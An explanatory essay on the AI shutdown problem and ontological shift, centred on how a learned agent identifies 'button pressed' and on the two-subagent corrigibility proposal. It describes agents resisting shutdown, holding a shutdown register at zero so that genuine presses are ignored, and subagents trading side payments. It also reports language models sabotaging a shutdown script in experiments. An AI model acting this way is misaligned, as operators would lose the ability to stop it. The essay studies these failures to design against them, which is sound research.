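# Ontological shift and the meaning of "button pressed" in learned world models

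## The shutdown button as a variable in a learned model

An AI system that plans ahead needs an internal model of its surroundings, and many systems learn that model from data. People give instructions based on their own understanding of the world, so an instruction such as "stop when the button is pressed" works only if something in the system's model corresponds to a pressed button, and still does as the system learns more. An *ontological shift* is a change in the model's basic variables and objects. AI safety researchers worry that an instruction written for the old model may mean something else in the new one, or nothing at all.

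This kind of problem is to be expected with a goal like human welfare. A button seems much safer because it is either down or up. It is therefore a useful case to study, since a problem that arises even with a button probably also arises with richer goals.

### The terms, with a house as the example

A *world model* is the internal model an agent uses to predict what it will observe and what its actions will do. Someone who has lived in a house for years can use her world model of it to cross it in the dark, and to predict that running the bath will turn the shower cold. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines the term for machines in much the same way, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes a loop. The agent acts, the environment changes state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the agent receives an observation that shows only part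 of the new state. A good model also predicts what would happen in situations that have not occurred. In an example from *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), people looking at a photograph recognise at once that the action shown would end in catastrophe if there were no water below.

An *observable* is a variable the agent reads directly from its inputs, as the householder reads a thermometer. A *latent variable* is one it has to infer, as the householder infers a leak behind the bathroom wall from a damp patch and a high water bill. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) defines a latent world model as one whose hidden state summarises more of the world than the current observation, changes in a way that helps prediction, and reflects what the agent's actions do. Training selects for a hidden state that predicts well, but it doesn't label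 any part of that state "leak".

The *ontology* of a world model is the set of variables, objects and relations it uses to describe the world. If a householder has always thought of "the damp" as one thing, her ontology shifts when she learns that it is a leak in one room and condensation in another. If she had only become more certain that the damp was spreading, she would have changed a probability but kept the same ontology.

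*Grounding* is the link between a variable in a model and what it stands for in the world. For example, the label "kitchen" on a fuse-box switch is grounded in the circuit that the switch cuts. An electrician who rewires the house can break that link without changing the label.

A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes, so an agent can compare a warm house and a large bill with a cool house and a small one. An expected-utility maximiser picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. *Value specification* is a broader term for any statement of what an agent should pursue or obey, written in terms of some set of variables. A note telling a house-sitter to turn off the heating "if it gets too warm" is a value specification, and the house-sitter has to work out which room's temperature it refers to.

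Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, illustrate the general difficulty with an agent whose goal is to have as much diamond as possible, with "diamond" defined exactly, as an arrangement of atoms. The agent's world model may be an arbitrary computer program that predicts its observations well but has no line marked "atom", so it is unclear how to find the diamonds in it. They call this the ontology identification problem. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the online reference work Arbital, separates this problem from ignorance about diamonds, since people might know exactly what diamonds are and still not know how to find them in the agent's model. The problem is worse when the model changes. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gave the name "ontological crisis"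 to the case where an agent's goal is no longer well defined after it replaces its model.

### The shutdown problem

A simple program can't prevent its user from shutting it down. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) considered agents capable enough to interfere with shutdown, for instance by disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building other agents that have no button.

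Their model has three steps. The agent takes an action. The programmers then press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent receives one observation. Finally the agent takes a second action. The programmers have one utility function for normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent

- shuts down if they press the button,
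- has no incentive to prevent a press,
- has no incentive to cause one,
- builds new agents only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands, and
- otherwise does its normal work.

The obvious way to combine the two functions is to use the work function when the button stays up and the shutdown function when it is pressed. Soares and colleagues proved that this can fail in two ways. If shutting down scores too low, the agent will give something up to make a press less likely. If it scores too high, the agent will make a similar sacrifice to get the button pressed, perhaps by deliberately doing harm so that the programmers press it.

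In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) describes the task as designing an agent that shuts down when the button is pressed, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues goals competently. His theorems apply to more than expected-utility maximisers. In the basic setting, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and these choices affect only the probability of a press. Given six conditions on the agent's preferences and foresight, an agent that prefers the unpressed outcome will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers the pressed outcome will reliably cause a press. Giving up some of these conditions would make the agent useless (one amounts to thinking a single step ahead), and Thornley found none that designers would clearly benefit from dropping.

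Both formulations take "pressed" as given. Soares and colleagues formally define it by what the agent observes. They call a subset of the possible observations Press and stipulate that an observation in this subset indicates a press. Thornley treats it as a state of the environment, in which the agent shuts down immediately. He also calls an agent "shutdownable" if it shuts down when people want it to, and says a button would ensure this if people could press it whenever they wanted and the agent always responded. These two conditions link people's wish for shutdown, the press, and the signal the agent receives. Assuming that they hold is a fair simplification for proofs about incentives, but conditions like these sometimes fail, so whoever builds the agent needs to know which of the three it should respond to.

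Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the incentive results need substantial further assumptions before they support fears of existential catastrophe. He also replaces the button with a more general "shutdown request", which may arrive by button or in some other way. This seems closer to how people would stop many real systems, but it makes it harder to tell whether a request has occurred, since a button at least has an electrical contact to check. Even an agent that is perfectly willing to shut down has to recognise the request, so the question of what counts as one remains whoever is right about incentives.

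One experiment that Thorstad discusses suggests that whether a model resists shutdown can depend a good deal on how well it understands its instructions. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that calling for the next problem would run a shutdown script. Three models from 2025 (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. Explicit instructions to comply cut this to almost nothing in two of them, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72% of cases. A Google DeepMind team then told three leading models that complying meant continuing to call for the next task, and the resistance disappeared. The evidence covers only one task and a handful of models, but some of what looked like unwillingness may have been uncertainty about what the instruction meant.

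### One button, three variables

Picture a machine with a red button on the wall, and a wire running from the button to the machine's computer. The *operator* is the person entitled to press the button. Three variables describe any given day, each with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- W: the operator wants the system off.
- C: the button's contact is closed.
- R: the register in the computer, a small piece of memory, reads "pressed".

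The probabilities below are invented, with an eye to easy arithmetic.

| Kind of day | W | C | R | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Genuine press | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Genuine press, broken wire | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| False signal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |

Of the three, only R is an observable. The agent has to infer C and W.

"Pressed" could mean any of them, and each reading has some merit. C is what the word literally means. W is the reason for having a button. R is exact and comes closest to the formal definition in *Corrigibility*, but basing a goal on it is risky. Soares and Fallenstein warn that very capable agents scored on their observations are likely to seize control of the observation channel, which here is a wire and a few bits of memory.

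Experience gives the agent little help in choosing among the three variables. All three have the same value on 98% of days (0.90 + 0.08). Each equals 1 on 9% of days, so the long-run count of presses is the same whichever one the agent counts. If the days are independent, a stretch of thirty days has about a 55% chance (0.98 to the power 30) of containing no disagreement. The agent may learn nothing even from a day when the variables disagree. When the wire breaks, the register reads 0, just as it does when nobody has touched the button, so the agent needs other evidence, such as a camera or an annoyed operator, to notice the difference.

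W and C are even harder to tell apart, because they match in every row. An agent could not learn from any number of such days which of the two its instruction refers to. They would differ on a day when a cleaner leaned on the button while dusting, closing the contact when the operator did not want a shutdown (C = 1, W = 0). The table includes no such day, so an agent that has learned only from the table has never encountered one.

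### Seeing a press and setting one

An agent can use a variable like C or R in two ways. It can learn the variable's value and revise its other beliefs accordingly, which is *conditioning*. It can also work out what would happen if something set the variable to a given value from outside, which is an *intervention*, written do(R = 1). The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes an intervention as surgery on the model that replaces the rule normally determining the variable with a fixed value and deletes every arrow leading into it. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) gives the example of a garden sprinkler. Someone who sees that the sprinkler is on may infer that the season is dry, but she learns nothing about the season if she turns it on herself.

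The operator's wish causes the button press, and the press causes the signal (W → C → R). These arrows are a further part of the world model, not contained in the table.

Before looking at the register, the agent assigns a probability of 0.09 to W = 1, meaning that the operator wants the system off. Seeing R = 1 leaves two kinds of day, the genuine press (0.08) and the false signal (0.01), so the probability of W = 1 rises to 0.08/0.09, or about 0.89. Suppose instead that a technician writes "pressed" into the register with a test program. This intervention, do(R = 1), cuts the register off from the wire, so the probability of W = 1 stays at 0.09.

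The contrast is sharper for C. On the table's days, learning that C = 1 makes W = 1 certain, but under do(C = 1) the probability of W = 1 stays at 0.09. The signal is downstream of C, so the probability of R = 1 becomes about 0.89, provided the wire fails as often as before. On the other 91% of the imagined days, the contact is closed and the operator wants nothing. That is the cleaner's combination, so most of the days considered by an agent that reasons by intervention are of a kind it has never observed. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) proves the general point on an equally small model, in which a hidden two-valued cause determines two other variables. Observing one of them makes the other certain, while setting it leaves the other's probability unchanged.

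Soares and colleagues ran into this difference in one of their own designs. They adjusted the shutdown function so that the agent would expect equal utility whether or not the button was pressed, hoping to remove any reason to interfere with it. The resulting agent plans by conditioning on the button staying unpressed. If it only watches a coin toss worth 10 for heads and 0 for tails, it expects 5. If it first builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, an unpressed button implies heads and it expects 10, so it builds the arm. Under an intervention that holds the button up, the arm would not change the odds of heads, and the agent would expect 5 either way. They suggested that counterfactual reasoning might fix this, but left the details to later work.

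### Four open questions

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, took up that suggestion with an agent made of two subagents, one planning under do(unpressed) and the other under do(pressed). They say openly that the proposal leaves a class of "ontological issues" untouched, and one commenter, while raising other objections, agreed that the central remaining problems lie largely there. Put in terms of the button example, their questions are these:

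1. Do the parts of the agent agree on what "pressed" is? If one goes by C and the other by R, they will disagree on 2% of the days in the table.
2. Does the agent's notion match the operator's? By C the cleaner has pressed the button, and by W nobody has asked for anything.
3. Is the supposition "the button is pressed" the intended one? An agent can suppose do(R = 1), do(C = 1) or do(W = 1), and it will imagine a different day each time.
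4. Does all this survive learning? An agent that comes to describe the wall in terms of voltages and spring tension may no longer have a variable C for the instruction to refer to.

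## How a two-part agent uses the button variable, and what happens when its parts disagree

An agent that cares only about its work has a reason to prevent a button press. As *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* points out, its future self would stop pursuing its present goal after a press. In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, Wentworth and Lorell try to remove this motive by splitting the agent into two parts that each plan as if the button's state were already fixed. Whether this works depends on what each part takes "the button" to be.

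### The design

The setting is almost the same as in *Corrigibility*, with one action before the button's state is known and one after. A single action may be as large as building another machine. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the designers already have two utility functions, u1 for normal work and u2 for shutting down. They admit that nobody knows how to write either function, but keep the assumption because it was also part of the older problem.

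The agent contains two *subagents*, parts with their own utility functions and their own say over what the whole agent does. Each maximises an expected value, written E, where the bar means "given":

- The first subagent maximises E[u1 | do(unpressed), observations].
- The second subagent maximises E[u2 | do(pressed), observations].

Both subagents start from what the agent has observed. The first supposes that something from outside the world will leave the button up between the two steps, and the second supposes that something will push it down. Because these are interventions, neither subagent plans to affect the button.

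Both subagents must agree on every action. If either vetoes, the agent takes a default action, such as doing nothing. Wentworth and Lorell also assume that the subagents reason extremely well, that they can make binding contracts with each other, and that the default is not the best possible outcome for either. The last assumption fails if the default is to do nothing and no other outcome scores higher under u2. The second subagent will then veto everything, and the agent will never do any work. To avoid this, one commenter suggested adding an action identical to doing nothing except that it scores one point more under u2.

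### Three claims about how it behaves

The first claim is that the subagents will agree to let the button's state determine which of them controls the whole agent. The first subagent promises to follow the second's preferences if the button is pressed, and the second promises to follow the first's if it isn't. Each sees no loss in promising, because it plans as though it will never have to keep its promise. Control is assigned once the button's state is known, so the contract must define what counts as "pressed".

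The second claim is that the agent will keep its options open. In the first step it will do nothing that either subagent rates below the default. For example, it would probably not build a helper that pursues u1 forever, because the second subagent expects a press and would veto it. A commenter worried that this could also rule out sensible investments. An action that loses one unit of utility now and gains ten at every later step looks like a pure loss to a subagent that is certain of shutdown at the next step. The reply was that u1 and u2 need not be related, so an action that lowers u1 may not lower u2. That seems right, but it makes a good deal depend on how u2 is designed.

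The third claim is that the agent will leave the button alone, since neither subagent thinks it can affect the button. This depends on where the do() acts, because a subagent can disregard its influence on one variable and still care about its influence on the next variable along the wire. Wentworth and Lorell are less confident of this claim than of the other two. They worry that bets with outsiders, whose models still connect the button to the rest of the world, might give the agent a reason to manipulate it.

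A commenter pointed out that such an outsider could exploit the agent, because it will bet heavily that the button is independent of the person who presses it. In the button example, suppose an outsider sells a ticket that pays 1 if the operator's wish and the button's contact disagree (W ≠ C). They never disagree in the table of days, so the ticket is worthless. But under do(C = 0), the first subagent gives a 9% chance to W = 1 and values the ticket at 0.09. Under do(C = 1), the second gives a 91% chance to W = 0 and values it at 0.91. If both care about money, they will pay 0.05 for the ticket every day.

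The weakness that makes the agent lose money could also lead it to manipulate the button. An outsider who wanted the button left unpressed could pay the agent a small sum to distract the operator, and neither subagent would see any effect on the button to weigh against the money. One suggested fix is to add a third subagent that trades in the agent's internal betting market, uses the unaltered world model and does not care what the agent does. This should make the agent's betting odds sensible again. The person who suggested this fix had no argument either way about whether it would also restore the motive to influence the button.

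Thorstad argues more generally that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", a loss of performance in exchange for safety, of which the worthless ticket is a small example. The suppositions may be worth some loss of performance, since bargaining between subagents does not obviously work without them. *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem* describes a similar, failed attempt that used Nash bargaining, a standard rule for dividing gains between two parties. Its author notes that Wentworth and Lorell's approach differs in particular by using counterfactual expected utilities.

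### How the agent settles the bet

A theorem in *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) makes the first claim more exact. It applies to an agent that acts for two parties with different beliefs, and it describes the policies that are *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other. Under such a policy, the agent uses each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party. It also multiplies each party's weight in its decisions by the probability that the party's beliefs gave to what the agent has since observed.

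In one example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Half the cake is worth 20 to each of them, and the whole cake is worth 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, and neither cares about the colour. Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 27 (90% of 30), so both prefer the bet.

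The two subagents resemble Alice and Bob with more extreme opinions. The first gives "pressed" a probability of 0, so if their bet settles on exactly the variable they both assume, a press multiplies the first subagent's weight by 0 and the second takes over completely. This is the all-or-nothing bet that Wentworth and Lorell describe.

The theorem lets the two parties describe the world in different terms, but they must share the same sets of possible actions and observations. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives an earlier version in terms of how well each party's beliefs predict the machine's inputs. In the button example the only input is the register R, so R has to settle the bet even if both subagents are making suppositions about the contact C.

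Under do(C = 0), the register can read "pressed" only through a false signal, so the first subagent gives that reading a probability of 0.01/0.91, or 1.1%. Under do(C = 1), the second subagent gives it a probability of 88.9%, as worked out earlier. Both figures assume that faults are as common under the supposition as in the table. A reading of "pressed" therefore multiplies the second subagent's weight relative to the first's by about 81, whereas a bet on the supposed variable itself would shift the weight completely.

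A factor of 81 may not be enough to give the second subagent control. Wentworth and Lorell suggest giving most of the bargaining power to the first subagent, so that people can see what the system does when it is mostly working. If the weights start at 99 to 1, a genuine press with a working wire changes them to about 99 to 81. If the subagents' utility scales are comparable, the first, which prefers to keep working, would still have more influence. The designers could avoid this by imposing a simpler contract that gives the second subagent full control if R = 1 and the first full control if R = 0.

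Both subagents would then have to read the same variable. Suppose a camera lets the agent see the contact, and the contract specifies only "pressed". The first subagent reads C, and the second reads R.

| Kind of day | C | R | Does the first claim control? | Does the second claim control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Genuine press | 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| Genuine press, broken wire | 1 | 0 | No | No |
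| False signal | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

With a broken wire, each subagent thinks it has lost the bet and must obey the other. The first tries to shut the agent down for the second's sake, while the second tries to keep it working for the first's. With a false signal, both think they have won. In either case they cannot agree, so the agent takes the default action. If the default is to do nothing, the agent stops in both cases. The operator wanted it to stop when the wire was broken, but loses a day's work when the signal was false. This result is tolerable, but it depends on the default. If the default left some machine running, the agent would fail to stop in the same disagreement.

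### The signal between the button and the agent

One commenter objected that the third claim covers the button but not the signal that relays its state to the machinery that hands over control. The subagents may be certain about the button, but they are not certain about the signal, so they might leave the button alone and interfere with the signal.

Wentworth replied that the agent would interfere with the signal only to make it more accurate. Each subagent acts as though the button's state will certainly favour it, so any chance of a wrong reading is bad for it, and both should want an accurate one.

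The button example can test this reply. The test below is a new illustration, not one published by Wentworth and Lorell or their commenters, and it uses the same invented probabilities as before. Under the simple contract, the register's value determines which subagent has control. In the first step, the agent can also hold the register at zero, perhaps by soldering one connection, so that it will read "unpressed" whatever happens to the button. Each subagent values control at 100 points and no control at 0. The table gives each subagent's expected chance of control, first without the hold and then with it.

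| The first supposes | The second supposes | First subagent's chance of control | Second subagent's chance of control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 0 | C = 1 | 98.9% → 100% | 88.9% → 0% | The second vetoes the hold |
| R = 0 | R = 1 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | Neither gains, so a small cost deters both |
| C = 0 | R = 1 | 98.9% → 100% | 100% → 100% | The first gains and the second has no objection |

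When both subagents mean the contact, Wentworth's reply is correct. The first subagent would like the hold, because it removes the 1.1% risk that a false signal will take control away from it. The second vetoes the hold because it expects to lose almost everything. The first could offer to compensate the second, but it gains only 1.1 points from the hold and would have to make up for the second's loss of 88.9.

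However, the reason differs slightly from the one Wentworth gave. The first subagent wants the register to read zero, which is accurate only on its supposition that the contact is open, and the second wants it to read one because it supposes the contact is closed. The two vetoes together produce accuracy, because a change passes both only if it makes neither kind of error more likely. Mending the wire passes both, since it raises the second subagent's chance of control from 88.9% to 100% and leaves the first's unchanged. This agent therefore has some reason to maintain its own shutdown signal.

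When both subagents mean the register, neither worries about a wrong reading. Each is already certain of control, with or without the hold, so having to use even a little solder is enough to put them off. For the same reason, neither will mend the wire if doing so takes any resources. The commenter who raised the objection had anticipated this version, arguing that if the designers make the signal itself the supposed variable, an agent that copies itself may leave out the part that transmits the signal, since both subagents are convinced that the signal will arrive anyway. The button would then have no effect on the copies. Wentworth answered that copying is welcome as long as the copy also respects the shutdown signal, but he expected the signal to be accurate because both subagents fear a wrong reading, and here neither does. Wentworth and Lorell do say that they don't attempt to make the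 agent maintain the button in their design.

The dangerous case is when the first subagent takes "button pressed" to mean the contact and the second takes it to mean the register. The first sees the same 1.1% risk as before and proposes the hold. The second supposes do(R = 1), which cuts the register off from the soldered connection, so it sees no effect on its control and does not veto. If the work leaves the second worse off, the first can compensate it out of its 1.1 points. Once the hold is in place, the agent obeys no genuine presses of the button, whereas before it obeyed eight out of nine.

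Neither subagent has hacked the other or reasoned incorrectly. A subagent protects only what comes after the variable it supposes in the causal chain, because it cannot recognize the harm in an action that works by changing that variable or anything before it. A second subagent protects the wire and the register if it supposes C, but protects neither if it supposes R. In both cases, it does not protect the operator's access to the button.

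Swapping the two meanings produces a milder fault, because the agent still shuts down, though too often to be useful. If the first subagent supposes R and the second supposes C, the second still vetoes holding the register at zero, but it wants to hold it at one to remove its 11.1% risk from a broken wire. The first expects no effect from this and agrees, so the agent shuts down every day whether or not anyone has touched the button.

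In the dangerous case, a little uncertainty about the meaning of "pressed" may protect the button better than confidence in the wrong variable. Suppose the second subagent thinks there is a 1% chance that "pressed" means C after all. It then expects to lose about 0.9 points (1% of 88.9) from the hold, so it has a reason to veto. The first subagent's gain is still just large enough to compensate it, if the two measure their points on the same scale. With 2% doubt, the expected loss would be about 1.8 points, more than the first has to gain.

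### What sharing one world model would fix

An obvious remedy is to give both subagents the same world model. Their contract can then refer to a single variable, which might not exist if each learned its own model. (Whether separately learned models reliably share a variable is a separate mathematical question.) A shared model also gives the subagents the same probabilities for broken wires and false signals, so they will not make side bets about those.

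It does not prevent the dangerous case, however, because both subagents in that example already had the same three variables, arrows and probabilities. They differed only in which variable their do() acted on. The designers would have to make the subagents share this choice too, by marking one variable in the model and making both suppositions and the contract refer to it.

Even then they would have to choose the right variable. If they marked C, they would get the agent that mends its wire, and if they marked R, they would get the one that lets the wire rot. R is easier to mark, because marking C requires finding it among the model's latent variables. Even if the two subagents agree perfectly on a variable, it may not be the one the operator had in mind.

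### More days, more variables

One commenter warned that in an agent that runs for more than two steps, the subagents might bet everything on whether the button is pressed in the first round, then build a successor that follows the winning subagent forever and ignores the button. Another replied that this problem does not arise in the basic two-step model, which has only one opportunity for a press.

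For longer runs, Wentworth and Lorell suggest one subagent for each time the button could first be pressed, plus one for the case where it is never pressed. The subagent for day 5 supposes that the button stays up on days 1 to 4 and goes down on day 5. A thirty-day run therefore has thirty press variables and thirty-one subagents. The subagents make 495 suppositions in total, one for each variable that each subagent fixes, and the designers have to get them all right.

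The extra vetoes give some protection. To hold the register at zero for the whole month, all thirty subagents that expect a press would have to consent, and any that takes "pressed" to mean the contact would refuse. Holding it at zero for day 5 alone is easier, because only the subagent that expects its press on day 5 has anything to lose. If that subagent has attached "pressed" to the register, no subagent protects the button that day. If each of the thirty has an independent 1% chance of making this mistake, the chance that the button is unprotected on at least one day is about 26% (1 − 0.99 to the power 30).

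The bet also becomes harder to settle, because the first press happens only once. If there is a false signal on day 3, the subagents that go by R will treat the bet as over and the day-3 subagent as the winner. Those that go by C will treat the bet as still open, and the two groups will still disagree on day 4 and every day after. A disagreement between C and R therefore spoils the rest of the run, rather than a single decision as in the two-step version. The chance of at least one such disagreement in thirty days is about 45%.

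Wentworth and Lorell hope to extend the method beyond shutdown, with a subagent for every sequence of instructions that an operator might give through some interface. A single yes-or-no instruction each day for thirty days allows about a billion sequences. One commenter objected that such detailed control would need exponentially many subagents with vetoes, so even if each had only a small chance of vetoing, at least one almost certainly would. Another thought the numbers might be less of a problem in the narrower case of a button that someone could press at any moment. Subagents for neighbouring moments would want nearly the same things, so fewer of them would really conflict, provided they all identified the same thing as the button.

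## When two learned models contain the same variable

If the two subagents have each learned a world model, someone first has to check that both models contain the variable the subagents' contract refers to. Accurate predictions don't show that they do, because two models can predict the same observations equally well using quite different latent variables.

### Models that agree on every prediction

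Suppose a camera now shows the button's contact exactly, and three agents have watched the camera and the register for years. The first explains both the image and the reading by whether the contact is closed (C). The second has no concept of a contact and treats the register (R) as the basic fact, with the camera image as a slightly unreliable sign of it. The third sorts days into the four kinds in the original table. The three agents agree on the probability of every combination of image and reading, so no record of images and readings could show which agent has the right variables.

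Quine (1975), in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, raised the same problem about scientific theories. Johannesson (2022), in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, summarises the thesis as the claim that every theory has a rival that fits the same observations but contradicts it, and that the contradiction is not just a matter of vocabulary. Swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook would produce a book that contradicts the original, but Quine did not count this as a real rival because both books express the same theory in different words. He thought that a finite theory covering an endless range of observations must contain some "stuffing" that no observation requires, and that theorists have some freedom in choosing it. He left open whether every theory has a real rival.

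Johannesson proved that every consistent theory has one if a computer could list its axioms and it posits infinitely many unobserved things, such as numbers. He renames the theory's numbers, adds a separate arithmetic, and then adds a statement in that arithmetic which amounts to "this enlarged theory is consistent". By a consequence of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the original theory cannot interpret the result, so no dictionary translates the result back into the original theory.

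These rivals are contrived and would be surprising to find inside a trained network. Quine's way of dismissing the textbook is more useful here than the proof, because it suggests checking whether there is a dictionary between two learned models. Anyone who knows which of the four kinds of day it is also knows whether the contact was closed, so the agent that thinks in kinds of day has the variable C under another description. The agent that thinks only of the register lacks C, because when its variable is "pressed" there is still an 11% chance that the contact was open.

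### The same problem in statistics

Machine learning researchers often assume that a few hidden factors generate the data, and they hope to train a *disentangled* model, which gives each factor its own variable. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the data alone cannot guarantee this. The theorem covers two or more independent hidden factors with continuous values. There are infinitely many ways to mix such factors into new ones that each depend on all the old ones but have the same distribution and produce the same data.

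Suppose a house's warmth and dampness vary independently, each following a bell curve with the same spread. One resident describes the house by its warmth and dampness. Her housemate describes it by mugginess (warmth plus dampness) and dry heat (warmth minus dampness), which also vary independently along bell curves. Both can describe every day in the house, and no observation of the thermometer or the damp patches will show that either is wrong. The theorem extends this beyond bell curves, for example to factors that are equally likely to take any value in a range.

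*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the impossibility result holds even with unlimited samples. It also explains that the result applies to arbitrary data, while real data may have structure that makes a learning method settle on the true factors by itself. A method may therefore still do well on the data people care about.

The methods of the time did not do this reliably. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods and repeating each setting with 50 random seeds (arbitrary numbers that start a training run). The seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers could not pick out the good models without labels giving the true factors. The networks were small and the pictures simple, but the finding about seeds suggests that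 two subagents with the same design and data could still divide up the world differently.

### What extra information can restore

The housemates could settle their disagreement if they knew the season. Suppose that in winter the warmth of the house varies twice as widely as before, while the dampness varies as it always did. Warmth and dampness are still independent, but mugginess and dry heat now have a correlation of 0.6. If the true factors are independent in every season, mugginess and dry heat cannot be the true factors. The label "winter" helps because it marks a change that affects only one factor, even though it gives no information about what warmth is.

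Deliberate interference can also separate the two variables. If the operator held a drill, pressing the button on a day when she wanted the machine to keep running, an agent could learn to tell her wish (W) from the contact. The agent would have to know that the press was a drill, however, or it would see just another press.

Language models receive a great deal of varied information of this sort, since every text comes with a next word. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) modelled text as generated by hidden, human-interpretable concepts with discrete values. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) gives a theorem for systems that learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Under two conditions, the network's internal representation is a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of the individual concepts, given the text so far. The possible next tokens must be diverse enough to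 provide as many independent comparisons as the representation has dimensions, and the text so far must leave almost no doubt about the concepts.

So the model contains the concept, but someone still has to unmix it. The second condition may also fail for a button. A log that reads "the operator pressed the red button at noon" leaves little doubt that the button was pressed, but "the machine stopped at noon" could describe a press or a fault, and the theorem does not cover such ambiguous text.

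*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the existing guarantees as largely model-specific, with a separate analysis for each family of model. This is awkward for anyone writing a shutdown instruction, because they may not know what family of model the agent will be using in a few years. A guarantee would be more useful if it depended on the variable and held for any model the agent might have.

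### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, looked for a guarantee of this kind. Their paper has two agents called Alice and Bob (no relation to the owners of the cake-cutting robot). Each has learned a probabilistic model with at least two observables, X1 and X2, and some latent variable of its own, which may be a bundle of several. Wentworth and Lorell make these assumptions:

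- Alice and Bob agree on how to divide what they observe into X1 and X2.
- They give every combination of X1 and X2 the same probability. They may disagree about anything else they observe.
- Each agent's latent fully explains the connection between X1 and X2.

The last assumption is *mediation*, which means that once the latent Λ is known, X1 gives no further information about X2: P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × P(X2 | Λ). For example, early rolls of a loaded die help to predict later ones only because they reveal how the die is loaded. Someone who already knew how it was loaded would learn nothing more about later rolls from the early ones.

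A latent is *redundant* if X1 and X2 are each enough on their own to determine it exactly. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which a viewer can tell from any one of several small patches.

A *natural latent* has both properties. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close, if X1 and X2 are the detailed states of two well-separated parts of the gas. Either part is enough to measure the temperature, and the two states share practically no information beyond it.

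### Why a natural latent survives translation

The first theorem is that any latent with the mediation property determines the value of any latent with the redundancy property. Wentworth and Lorell explain this in terms of information flow. If X1 and X2 each reveal the bicycle's colour, then they share that information, and all the information they share has to pass through the mediator.

In the exact case, the proof is short. Fixing the mediator at some value makes X1 and X2 independent. The redundant latent can still be computed from either one, and the two results always match. But independent quantities can always match only if neither varies, just as two separately tossed coins will always match only if both are two-headed or both are two-tailed. So the redundant latent has a single value for each value of the mediator.

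Suppose Alice's latent is natural, and therefore redundant. Bob's latent mediates by assumption, so it determines the value of Alice's. Alice can conclude this without knowing anything about Bob's model beyond the assumptions above. If Bob's latent is also natural, each determines the other, so the two are the same variable up to relabelling.

The second theorem is that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural. For the "only if" part, Bob could use X1 itself as his latent. This is allowed because someone who already knows X1 can learn nothing more about it from X2. Alice's latent must be a function of Bob's, so it must be computable from X1 alone. Bob could also have chosen X2, so her latent must be computable from X2 alone as well, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

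Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the result to choose concepts that will carry over to later theories, provided that the old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly and the new one explains all the interactions between them. Here, Alice and Bob are the same scientific community before and after it adopts the new theory.

The result guarantees only that a function from Bob's latents to Alice's exists. That function could be very complicated, and Bob need not have any single variable that corresponds to hers. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have the hard work of figuring out which words refer to which natural latents. The diamond-loving agent of Soares and Fallenstein would therefore still have to search its model for the diamonds, though the model would contain something that represents them.

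Natural latents also don't always exist. An exact one requires a variable that X1 and X2 always agree on and that accounts for everything they have in common. The camera and the register have no such variable, because all four combinations of their readings occur. Most interesting cases are approximate, so it matters how much error the theorems allow.

### Measuring the error with a coin

The theorems measure error in *bits* of entropy, where entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy, a flip that lands heads 99% of the time has about 0.08 bits, and one that always lands heads has none. H(C | R) is the average uncertainty that remains about C once R is known.

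With two observables, the other agent's latent determines the redundant latent with an error of at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Wentworth and Lorell work this out for an example in which Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. She considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. For each batch she records the median, that is, whether heads or tails came up more often.

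The bias mediates perfectly because the flips are independent given the bias. The median is nearly redundant because both batches usually have the same median. The medians may differ if the bias is within about 0.03 of a half, which has a probability of about 6%. The first median is then close to a toss-up even for someone who has seen the second batch. That suggests an error of roughly 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058. The general bound is then 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. In this example, 0.058 bits is enough because Carol can work out the first median from the first batch without error. Wentworth and Lorell leave the proof as an exercise for the reader.

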